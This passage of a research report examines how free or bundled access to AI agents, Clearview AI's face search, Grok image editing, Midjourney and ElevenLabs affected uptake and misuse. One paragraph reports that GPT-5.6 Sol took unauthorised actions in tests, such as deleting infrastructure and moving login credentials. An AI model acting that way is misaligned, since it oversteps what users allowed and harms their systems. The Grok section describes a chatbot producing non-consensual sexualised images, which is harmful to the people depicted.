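Use rose much faster after the merger. Codex had about 5 million weekly users in early June. In mid-July, within days of the merger, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had 8 million, according to the Chinese journalist 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. The total reached 10 million by 21 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) describes that figure as self-reported and as a count of weekly users, not paying ones. By 29 September the total was more than 35 million, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*.

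The sevenfold rise is the best evidence that bundling widened the audience, but it is weak. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the day of the merger and had lifted a cap on how much people could use Codex in five hours. 董 also reports that Anthropic responded within hours of OpenAI's announcement of 7 million users by extending a promotional price and raising Claude Code's weekly limits by half, so price competition was increasing too. The later totals include ChatGPT Work, which didn't exist in June, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The 35 million users are only about 3 per cent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom could have opened an agent and didn't.

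Better models probably created most of the demand and easier access let it spread, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Johnston and colleagues combined all four personal plans. OpenAI could separate the two effects better than outsiders could. It could compare Free users with Plus users in the weeks around 2 February, since only Free users gained access that day, and report how many Free users stopped when their limits changed.

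### What people outside software achieved

Uptake figures don't show whether new users could do anything with the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) addresses that question using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. It covers sessions in which a person exchanged messages with the agent, and excludes automated use and use through other companies' programming tools. Cowork isn't among the products it lists.

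Anthropic handled occupation differently from OpenAI. Its classifier looked for clues such as file names, legal filings or clinical data, and Anthropic instructed it not to treat coding as a sign that someone was a programmer. A lawyer who built a script to find missing clauses in contracts therefore counted as a lawyer. The classifier inferred an occupation in about 70 per cent of sessions. Anthropic's method is more useful for studying non-expert users because it can identify people from other fields who write software.

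Anthropic counted a session as successful if a model judged from the transcript that the person had done what they set out to do. Anthropic also used a stricter measure, verified success, which required hard evidence such as code passing its tests or the user confirming that the result was right.

People in software jobs reached verified success in 34 per cent of sessions that produced code, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else. With partial successes included, the rates were 89 and 88 per cent. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than software engineers. Managers may be good at giving instructions, or they may just be more likely to tell the agent that it has done well, which would count as evidence of success.

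Knowledge of the subject made a larger difference. Claude, Anthropic's model, rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. The rating didn't depend on programming skill, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and spotting a case that it got wrong. Anthropic then compared sessions by similar users that matched in kind of work, estimated value, month and subject.

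| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the field helped nearly as much as mastery. A typical expert prompt also led the agent to take 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice prompt.

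These results have several weaknesses. A model rated both the user's expertise and the outcome, and a successful session may have raised the expertise rating. Many scientists and financial analysts have years of coding experience despite working outside software, so the narrow gap between occupations doesn't prove that complete beginners do as well as professionals. People in the sample had also chosen to use Claude Code, often before Cowork existed, and were probably more comfortable with computers than the average office worker who finds an agent in a menu.

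In Anthropic's study of coding agent sessions, complete novices gained the least from the agent, and people who understood a field well and lacked only the ability to write software gained the most. This suggests that the more dangerous newcomers may be people with relevant expertise, such as a fraudster who knows exactly how a bank checks a payment, rather than the unskilled people who are the usual worry. The study covered ordinary work, however, so applying its findings to crime is a guess. Anthropic's separate analysis of banned accounts is closer to the subject.

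A low success rate is also less reassuring when people can try again for almost nothing. If each attempt had an independent 15 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. The true figure would be lower because attempts at the same task aren't independent, and whatever made the first attempt fail will often make the tenth fail too.

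### How dangerous the models behind the agents are

Codex and ChatGPT Work both ran on GPT-5.6, which comes in three versions: Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the safety report on these models, treats all three as High for cybersecurity. High is the second-highest risk level, below Critical, in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for sorting models by risk. Sol and Terra could find software weaknesses and produce parts of an attack, but in testing they couldn't carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves.

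Because ChatGPT Work was in the desktop app on every plan, free users could use an agent whose model was rated High. Ordinary chat models had also reached that level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the company's first Instant chat model to be treated as High, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* lists the same rating for the August models that replaced it.

OpenAI says it matched the safeguards to each model's abilities. In its launch notices, free and paid plans differ in how much people can use and which products they get. Free users didn't get dots, for example. A usage cap slows down someone who wants to probe thousands of websites, but it does little to stop someone who needs one working piece of malicious code.

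A High rating is based on difficult security tasks and is a poor guide to what a beginner could do with the model. The safeguards should stop the model from doing the worst of these tasks for the public. OpenAI has a separate version for security researchers, GPT-5.6-Cyber, that refuses far fewer of their requests, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

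According to a summary by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI argues that giving many people access to cyber capabilities makes everyone safer, because GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them. This is a good argument for giving the model to people who maintain software, but a much weaker one for giving the same abilities to someone who wants help with expense receipts, since that person won't be fixing security holes. The company would lose little by restricting security work for such users, if it could tell them apart from programmers.

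### Careless users

The agents can also do damage by accident. By default, OpenAI confined Codex in the desktop app to the folder the user was working in and had it ask permission before running commands that needed more, such as internet access. This protects novices only if they read and understand the request. Companies can also set rules for all their employees' agents, but people using Codex on a personal plan have no administrator to do this. With dots, users must explicitly agree before the agent changes a password or permanently deletes data, according to Business Standard.

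These precautions matter more because newer models don't always follow their instructions, and an office worker might not know about a server that a model deletes. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security, reports that in OpenAI's tests GPT-5.6 Sol took actions users hadn't authorised more often than GPT-5.5 did, including deleting infrastructure and moving login credentials.

Users can also cause harm by accident when they publish what they build. In June OpenAI let business customers use Codex to build small websites and apps and share them with colleagues. The version OpenAI announced in July could also publish them on the open internet through a link. A salesperson could now publish a customer dashboard that no programmer had looked at, without realising that strangers could see the customers' details.

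Neither company's study measures this kind of damage. Under Anthropic's measure, a session can count as a verified success when the code passes its tests and the user is pleased, even if the finished app exposes private records to anyone who finds its address.

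## Leaked records of Clearview AI's free trials for police

Clearview AI never disclosed who used its face search, but an anonymous source gave BuzzFeed News internal records of searches from 2018 to February 2020. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, chose which figures about their coding agents to release. In the last months the records cover, any US police officer could start a free trial without a superior's approval, so they show how a misuse-relevant tool spread with almost no oversight.

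### How the face search works

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) describes how Clearview matches faces. A program copies pictures that contain faces from public web pages and stores them with each page's title and link. A neural network then turns each face into a vector, a list of 512 numbers that describes it. When a user uploads a photo, the network makes a vector from that face too, and the software compares it with all the stored ones. The user gets a list of likely matches, each linked to the page it came from.

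Clearview told the regulators that it held no names or addresses, so users had to follow the links and work out who the person was. Judging whether a match is right takes skill, even though uploading a photo does not.

### From an emailed offer to a search

Companies that sell to police usually go through a department's purchasing process. Clearview also went straight to individual employees, as office software firms such as Slack and Dropbox do, hoping they would persuade their departments to pay. BuzzFeed News found that it offered trials to seemingly anyone with a government or police email address. In November 2019, the company told police in Lakeland, Florida, that the trial had "no strings attached" and took one minute to install. It told officers to "run wild", to try the tool on friends and family, and to invite colleagues. Clearview's emails encouraged police in Victoria, Australia,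 to run more than 100 searches during the trial, and at least six officers there signed up, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI pushes further police adoption in Australia*.

The zero-price effect may have helped Clearview spread, but price was probably a smaller obstacle than the need for approval. Police in Wyomissing, Pennsylvania, paid only $1,000 for a licence. An officer could start a free trial without asking for approval, so nobody senior had to consider whether the tool was accurate or legal, or whether staff needed training.

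Officers then told each other about Clearview. A crime analyst in Leawood, Kansas, tried it on a peer's recommendation and found that a detective there was already using it. An instructor at a National Guard training centre in Washington state signed up without permission and added the tool to a course for police officers. In October 2019, outside participants presented Clearview to officers from 21 countries who had met at Europol, the EU's police agency, to identify victims in child abuse images. Police in Sweden and Finland later traced some of their staff's use to Europol events, according to BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Offered Free Trials To Police Around The World* (2021).

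A trial could end in a purchase, a ban or neither.

| Body | Searches | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US Immigration and Customs Enforcement | More than 8,000 | Began a paid pilot in June 2019 and signed a $224,000 contract in August 2020 |
| Tacoma police, Washington | Nearly 800 | One officer's trial lasted a year; the department at first denied any use |
| Alameda police, California | Nearly 550 | Officers carried on after the city banned face recognition in December 2019 |
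| Los Angeles police | Nearly 475 | The department banned commercial face recognition in November 2020 |
| Texarkana police, Texas | More than 280 | The department stopped after a few months, citing reliability and privacy |

Free trials also made bans hard to enforce. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, paid for Clearview until the department banned it because the company would not fully comply with an audit. Some officers then signed up for free trials, according to BuzzFeed News.

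A police captain in Senoia, Georgia, moved from a free trial to a paid licence without any training. He had since used Clearview to identify one suspect, who was allegedly cashing fake cheques. He said he never relied on a match alone to get an arrest warrant.

Figures from Canada give a rough idea of how often trials led to sales. Clearview told the regulators that it had created 48 accounts for police and other organisations there, and only the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) became a paying customer. The 48 accounts probably represent organisations rather than individual users, since the leaked records list about 150 accounts at the Toronto police alone. The regulators' investigation began in February 2020, which may have put off other buyers.

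### How far the trials spread

By February 2020, more than 7,000 people at 1,803 publicly funded US bodies had run almost 340,000 Clearview searches. That averages about four people per body and just under 50 searches per person, but use varied widely. Ten of the heaviest users together ran about 70,000 searches, a fifth of the total. New York City's police, who had no contract, ran more than 11,000.

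Outside the United States, people at 88 public bodies in 24 countries ran nearly 14,000 searches. Toronto police ran about a quarter of them.

BuzzFeed News asked every US body on its list whether staff had used Clearview AI. In the counts it first published, which FlowingData's *Public agencies using facial recognition software without oversight* (2021) quotes, 335 confirmed it, 210 denied it and 1,161 did not answer. The other 97 presumably replied without a clear yes or no. A later version of the article moves two bodies from those that did not answer to those that confirmed use.

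Officials at 34 of the bodies that confirmed use said they learned of the trials only when reporters' questions prompted them to look. Another 69 bodies at first denied any use and then found some, according to Techdirt's *Documents Show Hundreds Of Cops Have Run Clearview Searches*. These two groups make up nearly a third of the bodies that confirmed use. In Chula Vista, California, a police captain insisted that officers couldn't sign up for such a trial on their own, then discovered that a few had.

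If all 69 are among the 335, then 279 bodies first denied using Clearview, and about a quarter of those denials were wrong. Some of the remaining 210 denials are probably wrong too. The sheriff's office in Bergen County, New Jersey, denied using Clearview, though the records list more than 7,800 searches there.

### Companies, investors and friends

In February 2020, BuzzFeed News reported that Clearview's client list included more than 200 companies, although Hoan Ton-That, its co-founder and chief executive at the time, had said on television earlier that month, "It's strictly for law enforcement." People at 2,228 organisations, including companies and public bodies, had run nearly 500,000 searches, and most of the organisations were on free trials. The department store chain Macy's, a paying customer, ran more than 6,000 searches, and Kohl's, another chain, ran more than 2,000. Forty-six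 financial institutions had tried the tool. The records also list five accounts at Home Depot, a retailer that said it did not use Clearview. Clearview's code of conduct required employers to authorise each user, but the company evidently did little to enforce this.

When Clearview developed its face search in 2017, its founders weren't sure who would pay for it and courted property firms, banks and retailers, according to The Irish Times' *Clearview*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from March 2020. The company only later settled on describing the tool as one for the police.

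Clearview gave personal logins to many of the potential investors it approached. In 2018 the grocery billionaire John Catsimatidis saw his daughter at a restaurant with a man he didn't know. He had a waiter photograph the man, ran the picture through Clearview and learned within seconds that the man was a venture capitalist. Hal Lambert, an investor in the company, showed the app to friends. Nicholas Cassimatis, an AI expert who had helped with an accuracy test, kept it on his phone. He said he had run dozens of searches as a party trick, in places such as bars and with people's permission. Ton-That described such logins as trial accounts, given to investors and partners as part of ordinary due diligence.

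The New York Times didn't report any serious harm from these searches, but the searches show that the safeguards of the time would not have stopped a user who wanted to stalk someone. Catsimatidis's daughter and her date did not know how he had identified the man so quickly. Victims of a malicious search might never know about it either, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that no one was harmed.

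### How much the records prove

The records are good evidence of behaviour because they don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but they have flaws. In 2020 a lawyer for Clearview said that the leaked information contained many inaccuracies, without naming any, and a year later the company would neither confirm nor dispute the data. However, Clearview admitted in February 2020 that an intruder had got hold of its customer list, and the 335 confirmations also suggest that the records are largely genuine. According to BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool*, its reporters corrected misspelled names, removed organisations they could not confirm existed, and could not verify use by every organisation on the list.

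A search in the records could be an attempt to find a suspect, a trade show demonstration or an officer looking up a colleague for fun. The total of 340,000 searches therefore overstates how many investigations used the tool.

The records also don't include a comparison group of similar departments that were never offered free trials, so they can't show how many officers would have used Clearview, or a rival, without one. Chicago police already had a face search tool that used mugshots, and turned to Clearview when that tool found nothing.

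After March 2020, Clearview required a superior's approval for trials and an administrator to monitor use. The leaked data end in February 2020, so they can't show how these rules affected use. Ton-That said that 3,100 police agencies had used the tool by March 2021, which suggests that it kept spreading under the stricter rules, though Clearview's fame by then may also have contributed.

The records contain even less information about harm. A detective in Forest Park, Illinois, told BuzzFeed News that he had seen false matches during his trial. A source also ran more than 30 searches for the reporters, some with computer-generated faces. Two of the generated faces, a woman and a girl of colour, returned matches to real people, including a girl in Brazil. None of the generated white faces did, but the test was too small to measure how often errors happen.

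As of April 2021, BuzzFeed News had found no wrongful arrests linked to Clearview. This is weak evidence that there were none, because some officers had discussed leaving the tool's name out of their reports. In Miami, a protester's lawyer learned from a television station that police had used Clearview to identify his client.

The RCMP said it used Clearview in 15 child exploitation cases and rescued two children. But police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, who paid $4,000 for a year of access, said the tool rarely returned matches because much crime footage is too blurred.

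### Regulators and the 2022 settlement

In February 2021 Canada's regulators found that Clearview had broken privacy law by collecting people's faces without consent and for an inappropriate purpose. Clearview disagreed, arguing that the pictures were publicly available. It had already suspended every Canadian user except the RCMP in March 2020 and stopped offering its service there that July.

Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police $290,000 over employees' use of Clearview, which the force said it had neither known about nor approved. Australia and France ordered Clearview to delete data, according to *Clearview AI*, a collection of BuzzFeed News' coverage.

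In the United States, Clearview promised in 2020 to cancel the accounts of all customers outside government and law enforcement. Utah's legislature passed a bill in 2021 that bars state agencies from accepting free trials of face recognition.

The best-known restriction came from the May 2022 settlement of a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other groups brought under an Illinois law on biometric data. The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* said Clearview would stop offering free trials to individual officers without their employers' knowledge or approval. CyberScoop reported the same, and added that a government watchdog had found the trials made it hard for agencies to track who was using the tool.

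The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* doesn't mention trials or an employer's knowledge or approval. It permanently bars Clearview from giving "paid or free access" to most private companies and individuals nationwide. It also bars access for "any individual government employee who is not acting in their official capacity" on behalf of an agency. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) has the same wording.

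An officer who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity is clearly not acting in an official capacity. The Tacoma officer who ran nearly 800 searches for his investigations is a harder case. The ACLU could argue that nobody acts on behalf of an agency that doesn't know what they are doing. Clearview could reply that investigating crimes is an officer's job, whether or not a superior has approved the software. The Illinois rules support Clearview's reading, because they bar the company for five years from giving state or local employees there any access, even "when they are acting in their official capacities", and the nationwide clause has no such words. The agreement also states that there are no restrictions beyond those it lists.

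The settlement may have changed little for trials, since Clearview had already required a superior's approval for two years. One of its lawyers said in a company press release that the agreement did not bar anything Clearview was then doing. The ban on private customers has more force because it turned a promise that Clearview could have withdrawn into a court order. The Illinois ban expires in May 2027.

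### Clearview in 2026

The leaked records list nearly 7,500 searches by staff of US Customs and Border Protection, which had no contract with Clearview at the time. In February 2026 the agency sought 15 licences for Border Patrol intelligence staff, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*.

In October 2026 the UK's Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge to a 2022 fine of more than £7.5 million. A tribunal ruled for the company in 2023, but a higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025. Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The dispute is about whether UK privacy law covers a foreign company that serves foreign police (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview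 AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

Clearview says its database has grown from 3 billion images to more than 70 billion, and that it records the photo, purpose and user for every search, according to Biometric Update. Those records would help an agency find an officer who misused the tool only if someone reads them and the officer stated the purpose honestly.

Clearview has also built a prototype called InquiryIQ, which follows up a face match by searching the web for the person's possible identity, address, employer and associates. The company says no customer has used the prototype and it has no plans to release it in its current form. A tool like this would do much of the research that Clearview's users have had to do themselves, though the prototype's interface displays a warning that some of its findings may be wrong.

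## Image and voice generators before and after free access changed

Clearview's records can't show what happens when a provider makes a misuse-relevant tool harder to get, but several makers of image and voice generators have cut back free access after a scandal. The best-documented case is Grok. Within about three weeks, its owner opened image editing to everyone on X and then restricted access twice, while outsiders counted the images.

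### Free image editing inside X

Grok could make sexual images well before the scandal. In August 2025 xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, including full nudity, to Grok's website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. Grok also has an account on X, the social network that xAI owned. Any user could tag the account in a reply and ask for a picture, which Grok then posted publicly. Between 20 and 22 December a growing number of users got Grok to make images of scantily clad people and then told it to make the clothes transparent, according to Harrison Dupré's timeline in *Live Coverage* (2026).

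On 24 December Musk announced that X users could edit images on the site with Grok. They didn't need the poster's permission, and the poster might never know. The feature was initially free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). This was bundling, because people who opened X to read the news could now also edit other people's photographs there.

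In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) studied 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January. About 8,500 users had requested them, an average of just over two each, which fits a crowd of casual users better than a small group of heavy ones, though the sample missed many images. About 53 per cent of the images showed people in minimal attire such as underwear or bikinis. More than 95 per cent of the posts that tagged Grok were replies, nearly always to someone else's post. Only 6 per cent of the images showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users. AI Forensics, where Bouchaud is lead researcher, adds that users could get the images with a plain request, without having to trick the system.

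Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. X's head of product said on 6 January that engagement on the site had reached a record high during four days of heavy traffic, but he didn't mention the images.

### Two counts of the images

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, based on data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images from the first week of January, one to identify images containing women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual. They then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the images Grok posted, or at least 1.8 million,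 were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives a higher estimate of about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or 190 a minute. The centre, a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023, scaled up from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in that period. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65 per cent, as sexualised. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, from which the group estimated a total of about 23,000.

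Most of the gap comes from what each estimate counted. The centre counted any realistic picture of a man, woman or child in underwear or swimwear. The New York Times reporters counted only women and described their estimate as conservative. Bouchaud's figures support the lower number. If 53 per cent of images showed people in minimal attire and 81 per cent of those people were women, then about 43 per cent of all images showed women in minimal attire.

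Sampling error has little effect on the centre's main estimate, because a sample of 20,000 puts the margin of error on the 65 per cent share at about one percentage point. It has more effect on the estimate for images of children, which is based on only 101 cases, so the total could plausibly be anywhere between 19,000 and 28,000. That range does not account for images sorted wrongly, and the researchers counted only people who were clearly under 18.

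Neither analysis measured consent. The centre didn't collect the prompts or the original photographs, so its 3 million includes pictures of invented people, pictures that were already sexualised, and pictures users requested of themselves. The number of people undressed against their will is therefore lower than 3 million, though it is probably still very large given how often users tagged Grok under other people's posts. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, looked specifically for non-consensual images and conservatively estimated about one a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator.

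Both counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. They leave out whatever people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

### How much the launch itself added

Grok published 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts, so output rose about fourteenfold. That period, 22 to 30 December, is a poor baseline for the new feature because the feature launched on the 24th. Neither analysis gives a separate figure for the days before the launch.

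Grok posted roughly 16,000 images a day from 22 to 28 December, around 100,000 a day on 29 and 30 December, and an average of 490,000 a day from 31 December. The first two figures could easily be wrong by half, because they come from subtracting rounded totals from different sources. Grok posted 4.6 million images from 29 December and 4.4 million from 31 December, which leaves around 200,000 for 29 and 30 December. Subtracting those from the 311,762 posted from 22 to 30 December leaves about 110,000 for the first seven days.

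If the reconstruction is roughly right, the launch alone didn't cause the surge. Output stayed fairly low for several days after Musk's announcement, then rose sharply when users began copying each other's requests and Musk joined in. This fits Rogers's point about visible results, because every picture Grok posted showed readers what to ask for.

The users probably didn't come mainly from older undressing services. Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour from Grok over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Other leading sites for such pictures averaged 79 an hour, according to *Grok image generation is now paywalled on X amid AI "undressing" controversy* (Thubron, 2026). Oh's comparison may have missed many pictures that specialised apps deliver privately. Still, Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital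 Hate, made a fair point when he told the New York Times that such tools had never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

### The paywall

Overnight on 8–9 January, Grok began telling people who tagged it that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The cheapest subscription cost $8 a month.

The paywall was narrower than that message implied. It kept free users' pictures out of Grok's public replies, but Thubron found that those users could still edit pictures with the button on X's website, or by holding a finger on an image in the app. They could also use the separate Grok app, which doesn't post its pictures publicly. Bouchaud made a sexually explicit video there from an unverified account, according to a WIRED article copied on SoylentNews.

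Both large counts end on 8 January, just as the paywall began, so they can't measure its effect. Conger and colleagues say only that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. Bouchaud told WIRED on 9 January that the prompts and results were the same kind as before, "just fewer".

Oh's figures are more useful because the same researcher counted before and after the change. Before the restriction she counted 6,700 an hour, 85 per cent of Grok's output, according to Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (2026). Afterwards she counted more than 1,500 an hour, about 60 per cent of Grok's public images, according to Geo News' *Grok's image generation now available to paid users only* (2026). The last two rows of the table follow from these figures.

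| Images an hour | 5 to 6 January, free | After the paywall |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised | 6,700 | 1,500 |
| Share of all images | 85% | 60% |
| All images | 7,900 | 2,500 |
| Images that were not sexualised | 1,200 | 1,000 |

Sexualised images fell by 78 per cent, while other images hardly fell at all. Losing a random four-fifths of users to the paywall would have reduced both kinds by about the same share. The free users who left may have been the ones making most of the sexualised images. X may also have begun to filter requests, or some people may have stopped because governments were threatening action and reporters were watching. Oh's totals are much lower than the 20,000 images an hour that the New York Times figures imply for the period, so she may have seen only some of the images, and her two counts are best compared with each other.

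AI Forensics found that users with verified accounts, a rough proxy for paying subscribers, made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, output would have fallen by 78 per cent. That matches the fall in Oh's count of sexualised images, although her figures imply a smaller fall, of 68 per cent, in all images.

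Purchases inside the X app had jumped 18 per cent by Thursday 8 January, according to Sensor Tower data cited by Geo News. The paywall began too late that day to explain much of the jump, although Geo News suggests it raised revenue. Publicity about Grok is a likelier cause.

The biggest gap in the evidence is what the free users did next. Some surely gave up, and others may have moved to the edit button or the app, where outsiders couldn't count them. Even if they had all moved to private use, one kind of harm would have been reduced, because Grok would no longer have been posting the pictures under the victim's photograph for friends and strangers to see. Users could still have made a picture and sent it to the victim's classmates.

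### Blocks that applied to paying users too

By 14 January Grok had also started to refuse requests from subscribers. Copyleaks found that it sometimes described a scene instead of drawing it, or produced a toned-down picture without the person requested (Gold, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry*). That day X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis for all users, including subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such images of real people in places where they are illegal.

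AI Forensics found that people in minimal attire appeared in about half of its sampled images in late December and in fewer than 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. The share had therefore begun to fall by the time X announced the new rule. The paywall was the only announced restriction for less than a week.

The two measures seem to have had different effects. Charging cut the number of pictures to about a fifth, but most of the remaining pictures were still sexualised. The filters cut the share of revealing pictures, also to about a fifth. If both effects held at once, the number of revealing pictures would have dropped to about 4 per cent of its peak (0.22 × 0.2). This is a guess based on two different samples, and no full count for the period after 14 January seems to exist.

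The new blocks were incomplete. On 15 January, staff at The Verge could still edit images in forbidden ways, according to The Washington Times (2026). A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rules also didn't cover the app or the website. Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after the curbs and found that its X account no longer produced sexualised images in the same volume, but the chatbot still made them even when told that the person hadn't consented (*Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*).

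Months after xAI's pledge, Grok's website was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, which disappeared after reporters asked about them (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*). By October 2026 the company had stopped people in the UK from using the standalone chatbot to make, view or share pornography (CNA, *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*). Ofcom, the UK media regulator, had finished gathering evidence on whether X broke the law in January but hadn't reached a decision.

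Free image generation is still available. In October 2026, SpaceX, which had bought xAI that February, introduced a single subscription for Grok, X and the Cursor coding agents. The free tier includes a limited amount of image generation, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Bundles Grok, X, And Cursor Into New Subscription Tiers* (2026). It also includes a starter allowance for the coding agents, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), so people who only wanted a social network now also have a coding agent.

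### The argument over charging

One reason to think a paywall reduces misuse is that it adds friction. Most people who digitally undressed a stranger on X in January were probably acting on a whim, because the trend was in front of them and the tool was free. Some would not have bothered to enter a card number, and the zero-price effect suggests that even $8 a month would put off many others.

The second reason is that subscribers are easier to identify, because they leave a name and card details that police can request. According to DW, the restriction was meant to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. Musk had said on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and that threat is easier to carry out against a user who has given billing details.

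A Downing Street spokesperson called the paywall "insulting to victims of misogyny and sexual violence" and said it merely turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, called it the "monetisation of abuse". Emma Pickering, who leads its work on abuse through technology, accepted that charging might cut the volume slightly and make offenders easier to trace. But she thought tracing offered little comfort when so few people are convicted of intimate image abuse.

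Oh's figures suggest Pickering was too pessimistic about volume, at least for publicly posted images, but she seems to have been right about tracing. After the restriction, people who had given X their payment details were still publicly making more than 1,500 sexualised pictures an hour under their own account names. Paying users are a small minority on X, yet they had made 22 per cent of Grok's images while the feature was free, so having a card on file hadn't put them off. Subscribers may have expected no consequences, or thought a picture of an adult in a bikini broke no law. Many countries' laws on fake intimate images left room for that belief.

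Charging also changes the provider's incentives, because the company loses money if it blocks a feature that customers pay for. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* described the restriction as a way to push people towards a subscription. Novak (2026) obtained complaints about Grok from the US Federal Trade Commission for *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, and some came from users who wanted fewer restrictions. X blocked the feature for subscribers as well within a week, but several governments were threatening the company at the time, and most providers don't face that much pressure.

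The critics' best argument was that X could have blocked the harmful requests for everyone and left ordinary editing free, which would have burdened legitimate users much less than a paywall. A paywall makes more sense when a provider can't tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, but a request for Grok to "put her in a bikini" under a stranger's photograph was easy to recognise as harmful.

### Midjourney's free trial

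People often cite Midjourney, an image generator, as an earlier case of a company ending free access to stop fakes. In March 2023, fake pictures of Donald Trump being arrested and of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat spread widely online. At the end of the month, Midjourney suspended its free trial, and its founder, David Holz, blamed extraordinary demand and abuse of the trial. Many reports linked the suspension to the fake pictures.

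Holz told The Verge that this was a misunderstanding. By "abuse" he meant huge numbers of people making throwaway accounts to get free images, which he suspected an instructional video in China had set off. The surge in accounts coincided with a temporary shortage of the chips that run the model, and together they were slowing the service for paying customers. He also said that the free trial had never included version 5, the new model that people thought had made the viral fakes.

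Holz had a commercial reason to play down the link with fakes, but the point about version 5 is hard to dispute. If the pictures came from that version, paying customers made them, and ending the free trial couldn't have prevented them. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, said he used Midjourney to make the Trump pictures. He was an expert on online fakes, and nothing about his case suggests he needed a free account.

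The episode shows how free trials fail to limit use. A trial that allows each account a fixed number of images does not restrict anyone who can open another account in a minute. Throwaway accounts also cause counts of trial users to overstate the number of people, and they mean that banning one account achieves little.

### ElevenLabs and cloned voices

ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, is a better example of a provider that started charging in response to misuse. It opened a test version of its service in January 2023. The technology site Motherboard reported that within weeks, members of the forum 4chan were sharing clips of cloned celebrity voices reading racist and violent text.

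On 30 January the company said on Twitter (now X) that it was seeing more cases of misuse, although most use was positive, and that it could trace any clip back to the user who had made it. It asked the public about three possible safeguards: requiring payment details or proof of identity, having users read out a set text to show that the voice was theirs, or having staff check each request by hand. A day later it posted that free, anonymous accounts had made almost all of the malicious content, and that only paying users would be able to clone voices. It also promised a tool for checking whether its software had produced a given clip.

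If ElevenLabs' account is accurate, it is some of the clearest evidence that free access attracts misuse. However, the company published no numbers, and free accounts could have produced most of the bad clips simply because they produced most of the clips. Comparing the rates of misuse on free and paid accounts would be more useful, but only the company could calculate them. It also didn't report how much misuse continued once people had to pay.

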